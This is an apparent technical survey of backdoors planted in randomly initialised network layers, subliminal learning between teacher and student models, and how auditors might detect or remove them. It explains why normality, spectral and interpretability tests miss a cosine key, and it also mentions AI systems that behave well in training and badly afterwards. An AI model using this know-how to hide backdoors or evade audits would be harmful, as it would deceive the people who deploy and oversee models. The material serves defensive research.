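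In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a student that could change all its weights also learned to recognise digits. When it could change only its biases (constants added to each unit's sum), its accuracy stayed near 10%, so the student needs to change its weight matrices to learn the task. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive how the number of auxiliary outputs limits the transfer. In their one-step analysis, three outputs let the student's digit predictions change in at most three independent directions for any one noise picture. They also argue that noise works better than real pictures because it affects all parts of the network, and they report experiments consistent with this.

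A similar effect occurs in language models. A teacher model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes starts to favour cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student need the same initial weights, and points out that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work that found some transfer between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) instead attributes the language-model effect to the adapters used for fine-tuning. In these experiments, teacher and student usually start from the same pretrained model, so the results provide less evidence about random weights than the digit classifier does.

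### Where the behaviour comes from

Neither a mask nor the random weights can produce the behaviour alone, so locating it in one of them might seem arbitrary.

The one-time pad, a simple method of encryption, has the same structure. The sender adds a string of random digits to a message, and the result looks random too. Nobody can read the message from either string alone. The random digits existed before the message, so they contain no information about it, and the message can only have entered through the other string. Likewise, honestly drawn random weights don't depend on the task, so everything specific to the task must come from the later choice of a mask, embeddings, a readout or a training signal.

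A rough count shows that these choices can hold enough information to specify the behaviour. The number of bits in a mask is the base-2 logarithm of the number of masks that keep the same share of weights. Zhong and Andreas measured the figure for the transformer, and the other figures are upper limits calculated from the published set-ups.

| Network | Random part | Later choice | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
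| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 69 million weights | Mask keeping 30% | 61 million |
| Fashion-MNIST classifier | 334,000 weights | Mask keeping 10% | 157,000 |
| Random transformer, memorising | Two inner layers | 263,000 trained weights | 107,000 |
| Digit student | 270,000 initial weights | 120,000 numbers from the teacher | 3.8 million |

(The three auxiliary outputs give two independent numbers per noise picture, because the student compares them as probabilities that add up to 1. The table allows 32 bits for each.)

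For comparison, the labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images contain at most 13 million bits, and those of the 5,000 clothing pictures that Christopherson and colleagues trained on contain about 17,000. Each mask could hold all the labels in its training set several times over. An attacker who can choose only a 32-bit seed can encode only 32 bits of information.

The proofs use the same kind of counting. Pensia and colleagues show that a random network can't be much smaller than their theorem requires, because it would have too few masks to approximate every target. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, study masks that keep exactly k of n random numbers. They require log₂(k/ε) to be at most nH(k/n), where H is the binary entropy function. Since nH(k/n) is roughly the number of bits needed to specify which k numbers to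 keep, the choice must contain about as many bits as the precision requires.

The random transformer must still carry out the addition, because there are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for the embeddings to store the answers. People designed its attention layers to compare and combine tokens, and the layers can do this even with random weights. The random weights provide many possible calculations, and the trained embeddings determine which of them the network uses.

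### What an auditor has to cover

The theorem of Pensia and colleagues applies to all target networks of a given size at once. A single honestly drawn random network therefore very probably contains a subnetwork for almost any behaviour that a smaller network could have, including every backdoored version of the bank's loan model. The bank can't reject random weights for containing such a subnetwork, because it would then have to reject every large network whose weights were drawn honestly.

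Snoogle could therefore deliver random weights that pass every possible test, and even prove that the seed was honest, while putting the backdoor in the mask. The backdoor would take up little of the mask's capacity. Specifying which ten of a picture's 784 pixels form a trigger takes about 74 bits. The mechanism that responds to the trigger would need more, but the Fashion-MNIST mask can hold 157,000 bits.

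Natale and colleagues describe methods for training one model across many devices. To save communication, the devices share a fixed random network and exchange masks instead of weights. An operator who audited only the shared network would learn nothing about what a dishonest participant had contributed. The operator has to examine the masks together with the random weights they select from, just as an auditor of a random transformer has to examine its embeddings and readout.

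The digit student is harder to audit through its training data, which consist of noise pictures and three meaningless numbers for each. An inspector would find no pictures of digits and no labels. To learn what the data could teach, the inspector would also need to know which model produced the numbers and whether the student started from the same weights.

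## What can tests on the weights reveal?

An auditor who receives a layer of supposedly Gaussian weights can calculate what any average over those weights should be, and how much it should vary by chance. Simple tests based on such averages catch most careless faults. They miss the cosine key because it changes all these averages by far too little to measure. Methods that look for exact arithmetic patterns in the weights can sometimes find the key, especially in small layers.

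### What simple tests catch

Collins and colleagues ran most of their tests of the cosine backdoor on layers with 1,200 rows of 64 weights. The 76,800 weights in such a layer should be independent standard Gaussian numbers.

The simplest tests pool all the weights and ignore their positions. In a correctly generated layer of this size, the variance of the pool typically differs from 1 by about 0.005. If every weight were 2% too large, the variance would be 1.04, eight standard deviations too high. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distribution with the bell curve and can detect differences of about half a percentage point in this layer. If a supplier used uniform random numbers with the right variance, the distribution would differ from the bell curve by almost six percentage points. But neither test would detect the sabotage attack of Grosse and colleagues, which rearranges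 the weights.

Checking row lengths reveals some faults that cancel out when all the weights are pooled. Suppose half the rows are 5% too long and the other half 5% too short. The pooled variance would look normal, but the variance of the squared row lengths would be about a third higher than in a correctly drawn layer, again a difference of about eight standard deviations.

A copied row has the right length and the right mix of values, so both tests miss it. A faulty generator that repeats itself could produce one. The auditor can find it by calculating the cosine of the angle between every two rows. Among the 719,400 pairs in a correctly generated layer, the largest cosine is usually below 0.6, while a row and its copy have a cosine of exactly 1.

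Covariance tests check for weights that rise and fall together, or for a direction in which the rows vary too much. By the eigenvalue threshold given earlier for the ReLU layer, a spike is detectable at this size if it adds more than about 23% to the variance. Higher moments can reveal a direction in which the variance is right but the distribution has the wrong shape. If the rows took only the values +1 and −1 along some direction, their average fourth power would be 1 instead of 3. However, there are 766,480 fourth-order averages in 64 dimensions, so this test needs many more rows to separate a real fault from chance.

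The auditor can also project all the rows onto random directions and check each projection against the bell curve. This works well for faults that affect most directions, such as a mixture of very long and very short rows.

### Why they miss the cosine key

The kernel formula derived earlier shows how good a guess the auditor needs. Suppose the auditor guesses a vector v for the secret key s and averages cos(2π⟨g,v⟩) over the rows g. In an honest layer, the result is close to zero unless v is very short. In a planted layer it is about

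−exp(−2π²‖v − s‖²).

A perfect guess of the key gives about −1, but a guess at a distance of 0.38 from the key gives only −0.06. With 1,200 rows, −0.06 is three standard deviations, about the least an auditor could notice. The key of Collins and colleagues has ten non-zero entries and a length of 6.3, so the guess must point within about 3.4 degrees of the right direction. A random direction in 64 dimensions is that close with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁸. A thousand times as many rows would help very little, extending the maximum useful distance only from 0.38 to 0.56.

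Testing one column of weights amounts to guessing that the key lies along a single axis. The key is spread over ten entries, so the guess is far off, and the distribution of a single entry typically changes by less than one part in 10¹⁰⁰. Row lengths and covariances depend on the variance along the key, which differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³³⁰.

The covariance test misses the planted random projection for another reason. The projection's rows have almost no variance along the secret vector z, instead of the intended variance of 1. But a layer with 100 rows and 10,000 columns always has at least 9,900 independent directions in which the rows don't vary at all, so one more near-zero direction doesn't stand out. The only sign of the planting is the slightly low sum of squared weights described earlier, which is weak evidence for a single layer.

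### An experiment with six tests

Collins and colleagues built the cosine backdoor with ordinary numerical software. In their main experiment, they trained classifiers on 6,000 examples with 64 inputs and 1,200 features. The backdoored model was right on 68.8% of test examples and a clean one on 68.4%, so the backdoor did not noticeably harm accuracy. The true key changed 86.9% of the predictions, and a random false key changed 48.9%. (Their tables give 82.8% and 84.3% for the true key at the same settings.)

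The default settings let ⟨g,s⟩ differ from a half-integer by up to about 0.1. When Collins and colleagues reduced this difference to about 0.001, the true key changed at least 99.8% of the predictions, while the false key still changed about 49%. This agrees with the margin condition in the proof.

They then ran six tests. Three examined the weights: two tests for normality (Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Shapiro–Wilk) and a count of eigenvalues outside the range expected for an honest layer. The other three compared the models' outputs on ordinary inputs. None flagged the backdoored model at the usual 5% level, with either the default or the stricter settings. They repeated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for ten combinations of input size, key size and number of features, and none of those tests flagged it either.

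To check that the tests were sensitive enough, they also compared two clean models, and again no test flagged a difference. They argue that sensitive tests should have flagged one, because two independently generated models are never identical. But both models come from the same distribution, so a good test should flag a difference only at its false-alarm rate, here 5%. A test that never flagged anything would have given the same result, so the comparison measures false alarms and not the power to detect a backdoor.

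Measuring a test's power requires a model with a fault that a good test should find. A cosine key of length 0.5 would be a natural choice, since it raises the variance along its direction by 14%. With 10,000 rows, the eigenvalue test would detect any excess above about 8%. With 1,200 rows, the excess must reach 23% to be detected, so the test would probably have missed even this poorly hidden key.

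The calculation above shows that the three weight tests could not have detected the actual key, which has length 6.3, in a layer of any feasible size. Their result confirms that the software behaved as the formulas predict, but it is not evidence about what stronger tests could detect.

A key with five non-zero entries should be easier to find than one with 40, because the hardness argument relies on a lattice problem with as many dimensions as the key has non-zero entries. Collins and colleagues expected the opposite, that the key would become easier to detect as it covered more of the inputs, and they took the lack of any such trend as reassuring. They do say clearly that they did not check their sizes against any known threshold for hardness, and that their results are not evidence that these sizes are secure.

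The experiment's main contribution is to show that someone with ordinary programming skills can plant this backdoor, and that an auditor who runs only standard normality and eigenvalue tests will not find it.

### A limit on all methods that use averages

The tests above are examples of statistical queries. In the statistical-query model, an algorithm chooses a bounded function of a row and receives the function's average over the distribution, to within some tolerance. It never sees individual rows, but it can use each answer to choose the next function. Many standard methods fit this model, including estimating moments and most forms of gradient descent.

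The lower bounds in this model concern non-Gaussian component analysis, a general version of the auditor's problem. The task is to tell an ordinary Gaussian distribution from one that has a different shape along a single unknown direction. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) states the known result for a hidden shape whose first m moments match those of a Gaussian. In d dimensions, the algorithm must either make a number of queries exponential in some power of d, or make at least one query with an accuracy of about d^(−m/16).

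The algorithm has to choose its function without access to the hidden direction. The function's average can reveal the hidden shape only through moments that differ from the Gaussian ones. A moment of order k depends on products of k coordinates, and in d dimensions there are about dᵏ of these products. A function chosen in advance is very unlikely to combine them to match the hidden direction, so the difference it detects shrinks rapidly as k grows.

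For example, when d = 10,000 and m = 32, the required accuracy is 10⁻⁸. An auditor who estimates averages from actual rows would need about 10¹⁶ rows, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rows.

The cosine key matches the Gaussian moments almost perfectly up to a very high order. For a key of length γ, most of the difference appears in polynomials of degree around 4π²γ². For the key of Collins and colleagues, that degree is about 1,580, and in 64 dimensions there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ different products of coordinates of that degree.

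The same technique is also useful outside the study of backdoors. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) uses a related hidden-direction problem to show that fitting a line to partly corrupted data is hard for statistical-query algorithms. Statistical-query bounds cover only algorithms that work with averages, but an auditor has the individual rows. The bounds depend on the moments, which hardly change as the pancakes get thinner, so they still apply when the pancakes are thin enough for another method to find them easily.

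### Searching for whole numbers

That other method is lattice reduction. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) introduces it with the lattice generated by the vectors (3, 2) and (1, 4), which consists of all the points reachable by adding and subtracting copies of them. Subtracting the second vector from the first gives (2, −2), which is shorter than either. The vectors (3, 2) and (2, −2) generate the same lattice and are closer to perpendicular. The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, performs such steps systematically in many dimensions. It runs efficiently, but it guarantees only a fairly short vector, not the shortest.

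A layer with a single input shows how this can expose a key. Suppose the key is 5 and two of the weights are 0.7 and −0.3. Multiplying them by the key gives the half-integers 3.5 and −1.5. The auditor doesn't know the key, but can see that the ratio of the weights is −7/3, a ratio of two small odd numbers. Two weights drawn honestly from a Gaussian would almost never have such a simple ratio.

With many inputs, 2⟨g,s⟩ is close to an odd integer for every row, so the list of these odd integers is almost a weighted sum of the layer's columns. Lists of small integers hardly ever come this close to such a sum by chance. The auditor can build a lattice from the layer in which any deviation from a weighted sum makes a vector much longer. The list of odd integers then becomes an unusually short vector, and lattice reduction may find it. Ordinary linear algebra then recovers the key from the list.

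This works better the closer the products are to half-integers. If they are exactly half-integers, the auditor can penalise deviations so heavily that the right vector is shorter than all others by an enormous factor, and LLL is certain to find it. Larger errors reduce this factor. LLL can return a vector that is longer than the shortest one by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so in a large enough layer even quite small errors hide the key.

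A rough calculation, which is not in the paper by Collins and colleagues, applies this to their layer. With the stricter settings and the more accurate of their two ways of generating the weights, the products miss by about 0.0001. In a lattice built from 180 of the rows, the key's vector should be about 18 times shorter than the shortest vector otherwise expected. Improved versions of LLL running on an ordinary computer can normally find a vector that stands out this much in a lattice of this size. With the default settings, where the products miss by up to 0.1, the key's vector would be about as long as many others and the method would probably fail. So the change that made the key reliable probably also made it possible to find, although the six tests had the same outcome in both cases.

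Exhaustive search is the other option in small layers. An auditor who knew which ten inputs the key changes would need about 4 × 10¹¹ random guesses to get close enough to the key, which is feasible on a large computer. An auditor who didn't know would have to repeat the search for up to 1.5 × 10¹¹ possible sets of ten inputs. Each additional entry in the key makes the search much longer, so it soon becomes impossible.

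Bogdanov and colleagues used LLL to search planted random projections for the whole-number vector x that minimises ‖x‖² + ‖Ax‖²/(κ²n), where κ again measures how close to zero the planted product Az is. The second term penalises any x for which Ax is not close to zero, so when κ is very small, the planted vector z gives by far the lowest total. In matrices with up to 50 columns and 3.3 times as many columns as rows, LLL failed to find z whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3), where m is the number of rows. For 15 rows and 50 columns, this limit is 10⁻⁵. The smallest κ that would keep the planting statistically hidden in a matrix of this shape is about 0.1, so LLL could find z only when κ was at least 10,000 times smaller than that.

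Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to make LLL useless beyond 50 columns, whatever the value of κ. This seems to overstate the planter's protection, because a program can reduce rounding errors by storing more digits, though it then runs more slowly. The Quanta article also describes a newer LLL-style algorithm that is much more efficient and makes larger problems practical. The experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues therefore shows where one standard program failed, and a determined auditor could probably go further.

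### Where the hardness assumptions stand

For large layers, the cosine backdoor still depends on the assumption that no efficient algorithm solves certain lattice problems. Researchers tested this assumption unusually hard in 2026, partly with AI.

The most prominent result is the quantum algorithm for structured lattices that Anthropic announced in November. In ordinary Learning With Errors, the noisy equations have independent random coefficients. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that the structured versions instead use blocks of coefficients in which one row determines all the others. This makes encryption faster and keys smaller, but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. The proofs for the cosine backdoor start from lattices without this structure, and the rows of a Gaussian layer are independent of each other.

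Even for structured lattices, the result is about how the attack's running time grows. According to Root.cz, this time is quasi-polynomial if the problem grows in a certain way, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the size but far more slowly than an exponential. Anthropic also published a version of the main claims in the proof-checking language Lean. In a statement quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic says the algorithm is much slower than older attacks at the sizes in use today. An independent panel of 21 researchers thinks it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says* reports that Anthropic found no better attacks for ordinary computers, which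 are the only ones an auditor has.

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four researchers who designed the cosine backdoor, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only that would make others trust it more.

A second line of attack comes closer to unstructured lattices. In the dihedral coset problem, the task is to find a secret shift from many quantum states, each combining a random position with the same position after the shift. An efficient solution that needed only a few such states would break Learning With Errors. In November, *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (Gupte, 2026) gave an algorithm for a version of this problem in which the numbers wrap around at a value with only small prime factors. GPT-5.6 Sol found the main algorithm in a conversation with Gupte, who had earlier helped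 prove that CLWE is as hard as Learning With Errors.

The algorithm doesn't break Learning With Errors, because it needs a quasi-polynomial number of error-free states and the known conversion from Learning With Errors supplies only a polynomial number. Boucher, Fouque and Shen found a similar algorithm by a different route in *Cyclotomic Cosets* (2026), but it also needs more states than the conversion supplies. A version that needed far fewer states, or a conversion that supplied many more, would seriously threaten the assumption that Learning With Errors is hard, but nobody has found either.

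A paper by a researcher named Simon also caused a false alarm by seeming to threaten some lattice-based encryption. fprox later added "update: No!" to the title of the post *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*

The successful attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, has little bearing on the backdoors. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's researchers found the attack in July with the model Claude Mythos Preview. HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognising when two structured lattices are the same up to a rotation, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out. This is a different problem from Learning With Errors. The cryptographer Léo Ducas told Leiden University (2026) that HAWK's particular design was weaker than hoped, but that the underlying mathematics had not failed.

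*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) uses CLWE to show that a basic classification problem is hard. The proof assumes that even algorithms that take somewhat longer than polynomial time can't solve Learning With Errors, which is a stronger assumption than the cosine backdoor needs.

These lattice results don't affect the ReLU backdoor, because it relies on the planted clique conjecture, which is about random graphs. That conjecture is still the weaker foundation of the two.

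If researchers discovered a fast way to find short vectors in arbitrary lattices, it would reveal the cosine key, because the lattice described above contains the key as an unusually short vector. The bank could apply the method even to a model delivered years earlier, provided it had kept the weights. The method would not expose a statistically hidden random projection, for the reason given earlier.

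## What can behavioural tests and interpretability reveal?

An auditor can also study a model's behaviour by feeding it inputs or examining the values its layers compute. For the cosine backdoor, this can't reveal more than reading the weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on any input, so the proof that no efficient test detects the planted layer also covers every efficient series of queries. Collins and colleagues mention adaptive querying, in which each query depends on earlier answers, as a tougher test that they did not try. If CLWE is hard, adaptive querying would also fail when the layers are large enough.

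Behavioural methods can still catch other backdoors. They also become more powerful once somebody uses a key, because the auditor can learn about the key from the altered inputs.

### Detectors for poisoned models

Researchers designed most backdoor detectors for attackers who poison the training data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Madry (2018) needed only 250 altered images to make a network misclassify more than 90% of test images with the trigger. They used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. To find such images, the auditor trains a network on the supplied data and records the vector of values in one of its later layers for every image with a given label. The auditor then subtracts the average vector and finds the direction in which the vectors vary most. The poisoned images tend to lie far out in this direction because they share a trigger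 that the network has learned to respond to. The auditor deletes the most extreme images and retrains. In their experiments, this often removed all the poisoned images, and the error rate on triggered test images fell to within 1% of a clean network's. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for the attack to succeed every time.

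The method can't find a planted random layer, because Snoogle uses the bank's own clean data and there are no poisoned examples to delete. The network the auditor trains for the test would also have its own, honestly drawn random layer.

Trigger reconstruction works on the finished model. For each class, the auditor uses gradient descent to search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign all sample inputs to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the auditor suspects a backdoor. The method assumes that the trigger makes the model choose one particular class, that the trigger is smaller than any natural pattern with the same effect, and that gradient descent can find it.

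The cosine key violates the first assumption because it turns approvals into refusals and refusals into approvals. An auditor could instead search for a vector that reverses answers, but the search has almost no guidance until it is within about half a unit of the key. The planted random projection gives such a search no target, because its key leaves the answer unchanged.

The ReLU key leads to one class, but the key isn't unusually small. In the earlier example, it raises the average output to 1.25. By the same formula, a change of the same length in the direction where the weights vary most by chance raises the average output to about 1.55. The search would therefore select a pattern unrelated to the backdoor.

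To prune a model, the auditor runs it on clean inputs, ranks the units by how active they are, and removes the least active ones until accuracy begins to fall. This works if the backdoor sits in units that respond only to the trigger. In a cosine layer, however, every feature varies between −1 and 1 on ordinary inputs and takes part in the reversal, so removing half of them leaves a smaller cosine layer with the same key. Removing rows from the planted projection doesn't help either, because each remaining row still nearly cancels the secret vector. Pruning is better suited to the digital-signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, at least if its checking routine stays inactive on clean inputs.

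### Explanations that ignore the weights

Interpretability research tries to explain what the parts of a network do, which could help an auditor find something odd in a random layer. Some popular methods are unlikely to help, though, because they give much the same explanation whatever the weights are.

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly matter most for a network's answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that such a map should change when the weights do. For example, the gradient of the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones in all layers, progressively through the network, or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels. According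 to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM depended on neither the weights nor the training data.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's outcome also depends on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object, a map that only traces its outline will look sensible for any network. The paper therefore uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random network, so it passed. A method can therefore fail the test because the task is too easy to distinguish a good explanation from an outline.

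### Features in random transformers

The same problem has returned with sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's values as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers then ask a language model to describe each feature, based on the texts that activate it most. They use another query to test whether the description predicts where the feature will be active in other texts.

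Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on random networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. A second did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and a third used the original weights from before training. They trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens and scored 100 features from each.

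In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. They differed more in smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random single-layer transformers. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if the token was repeated, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that the features in the random versions come from individual input tokens. Each token always enters the network as the same vector, and the random layers leave it recognisable. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe and predict, even though the network has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models this number tended to grow in later layers, while in random ones the features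 stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the autoencoders found more abstract features in the trained models, but being more abstract didn't raise a feature's standard scores.

Heap and colleagues also offer a partial mathematical explanation. Suppose an input has the form Dz, where z is a list with few large entries and D mixes them. Multiplying the input by a random matrix W gives WDz, which is still a mixture of the same few entries. A random layer can therefore pass on structure that was already in the text. Toy experiments suggest that random layers may also create some sparse structure, and the researchers leave open which effect matters more.

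In a follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that trained and randomly initialised models differ in how consistently autoencoders find the same features. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the autoencoders' starting values. They counted a feature as recurring if another run contained one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, though the automatic descriptions could still score highly. Some features of the trained model remained unstable even when the autoencoder was trained for longer, so one unstable feature is weak evidence of whether it came from a trained or a random model.

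In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They report that partly random autoencoders nearly matched trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. But the version that did best overall was much less random than it sounds, because training could move each feature's direction until its cosine with the random starting direction fell to 0.8. A feature could therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to its start, far above the 0.02 or so typical of two unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions.

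When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the differences were larger. In one comparison, the frozen version reproduced 58% of the variance in the layer's values, and the trained version reproduced 85%. On editing facts, the frozen version scored between 0.57 and 0.62, and the trained version between 0.72 and 0.74. Random directions still do surprisingly well, which is a good reason to distrust a high score reported without a comparison to them.

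### Comparing with redrawn networks

Suppose a method finds a plausible explanation in 95% of trained networks and in 90% of random ones. A plausible explanation is then only 1.06 times as likely in a trained network, so finding one is very weak evidence that the network learned something. The explanation may correctly describe a pattern in a layer's values, but if that pattern comes from the input, the explanation doesn't show what the layer contributes.

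*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a standard remedy, which is to run the same method on B randomised copies of the network and count how many score at least as well as the real one. If c of them do, the p-value is (1 + c)/(B + 1). With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon and found "significant" brain activity because they had deliberately left out a correction for running many tests.

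The paper applies this to probes, simple models that try to read a property from a layer's values. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers significantly beat the randomised copies. In a small Pythia model, probes on the token embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. Adding random layers on top reduced this to 38%, while the final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones. The comparison separates what the trained layers add from what was already in the embeddings.

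An untrained component's design specifies the distribution it should be drawn from. This leaves researchers less choice about what to randomise than they have with a trained network, where different choices test different things. The bank could draw 20 honest replacements for Snoogle's random layer, train a readout on each in the same way, and apply any interpretability method to all 21 models. If Snoogle's layer is honest, the probability that it gets the highest score is at most 1/21, whatever the method measures. The test is therefore valid even if the bank doesn't understand the method's statistics.

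A valid test can still be useless. If CLWE is hard and the layer is large enough, any efficient method will also rank the planted cosine layer first only about one time in 21.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study an easier task for the defender, who only has to decide whether one particular input triggers a backdoor. They describe it as a game:

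1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class of functions with yes-or-no outputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to tell which.

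The trigger x* has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose an f that outputs 1 on x* and an f* that outputs 1 on a random input instead. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

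With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/V, where V is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. About 80% of such samples contain no input on which f and f* differ, so the backdoor usually doesn't affect the new function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's answer.

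The proof bounds the probability of failure by about 15Vε, plus a term that shrinks as the number of votes grows. Suppose an attacker tampers only with the readout on a fixed layer of 10,000 features. The VC dimension, V, is then at most 10,000. If the backdoor changes one answer in ten million (ε = 10⁻⁷), the bound is about 1.5%, but each vote takes two million inputs and the proof requires hundreds of votes. The defence works in principle, but few banks have enough applications to use it.

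Christiano and colleagues prove that when the defender has limited computing power, every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. At least one artificial class, built from random functions, is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

Defence can be much faster than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and its output depends on which end point the input reaches. If all inputs are equally likely, at most about one input in 1,000 goes through 20 or more tests in a tree with 1,000 end points. But a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series of tests to single them out, so the defender can count the tests and flag inputs that go through unusually many.

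By contrast, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can scramble a general computer circuit so that no efficient defender can tell whether somebody has changed its answer on the given input. The construction starts with a function whose outputs look random. The backdoored version reverses one of those outputs, and the defender cannot tell what the original was.

A backdoor may have no idle parts, even without scrambling. Christiano and colleagues describe Thomas Read's example of a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. On random inputs, each gate in the formula still receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight. Methods that look for rarely used parts, such as pruning, would therefore miss the backdoor.

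These results don't apply to a planted random layer. In the game, the trigger is an ordinary input, and f* agrees with a clean function almost everywhere. The cosine key instead moves an application to a region of input space where ordinary applications may never occur. Honestly trained models that share the same training data give almost arbitrary answers there, so a vote among them wouldn't reveal a correct answer.

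Christiano and colleagues are interested in AI systems that might behave well in training and badly afterwards. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because nothing forces such a system to work with a randomly chosen trigger. They also worry that defending against the problem by retraining could reproduce it, since training would have caused it.

### Watching the inputs

Collins and colleagues suggest that repeated use of the key could show up in stored logs, but they did not test this. The kernel formula from earlier allows a rough calculation, which doesn't come from their paper.

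Suppose the bank receives a new application w and compares it with a stored one, y. It averages cos(2π⟨g,w−y⟩) over all the features. In an honest layer, this approximates the Gaussian kernel, which is never negative. With 10,000 features, chance alone would rarely push the average below −0.03. But if w is an application x with the key added, the average is about

−exp(−2π²‖x−y‖²).

If x and y are 0.3 apart, the average is −0.17, 24 standard deviations below zero. The bank can run the check with any stored application within about 0.4 of the customer's original. It will often have one, because a cosine model can learn about an application only from training examples at roughly that distance. An honest but unusual application gives an average near zero, so the bank wouldn't mistake it for a use of the key.

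The customer could try to disguise the key by adding a small random vector v. By the kernel formula, this weakens both the reversal and the bank's signal by the same factor, exp(−2π²‖v‖²). With a v of length 0.2, both keep 45% of their strength, and the bank's signal is still about 11 standard deviations from zero. Once the bank has found a pair of applications that differ by the disguised key, that difference is close enough to the original key for gradient descent to recover it.

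A similar check can work for the planted random projection, which should roughly preserve distances. If a customer submits x+z and the log contains x, the two inputs are far apart but have almost the same projection, which almost never happens with honest inputs. If inputs have 10,000 entries, z has a length of 100, so a stored input that is merely similar to x helps only if it differs from x by no more than about one unit per entry. Photographs of different objects differ by far more, which would hide the effect of z.

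Neither check would find the signature backdoor, because its alterations differ from one input to the next.

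## Can the risk be removed without detecting anything?

The bank doesn't have to find out whether Snoogle planted anything. An untrained layer contains nothing learned from data, so the bank can throw it away, draw a new one from the specified distribution, and retrain the layers after it.

### Drawing a new layer

The new weights are independent of the old key s. In a new cosine layer, ⟨g,s⟩ is no more likely to fall near a half-integer than anywhere else, so adding s has the same effect as adding any other vector of that length. It still changes about half the answers, but the key holder can no longer tell which ones. The same remedy works for the planted projection, because the procedure of Bogdanov and colleagues differs from honest training only in how it generates the first layer.

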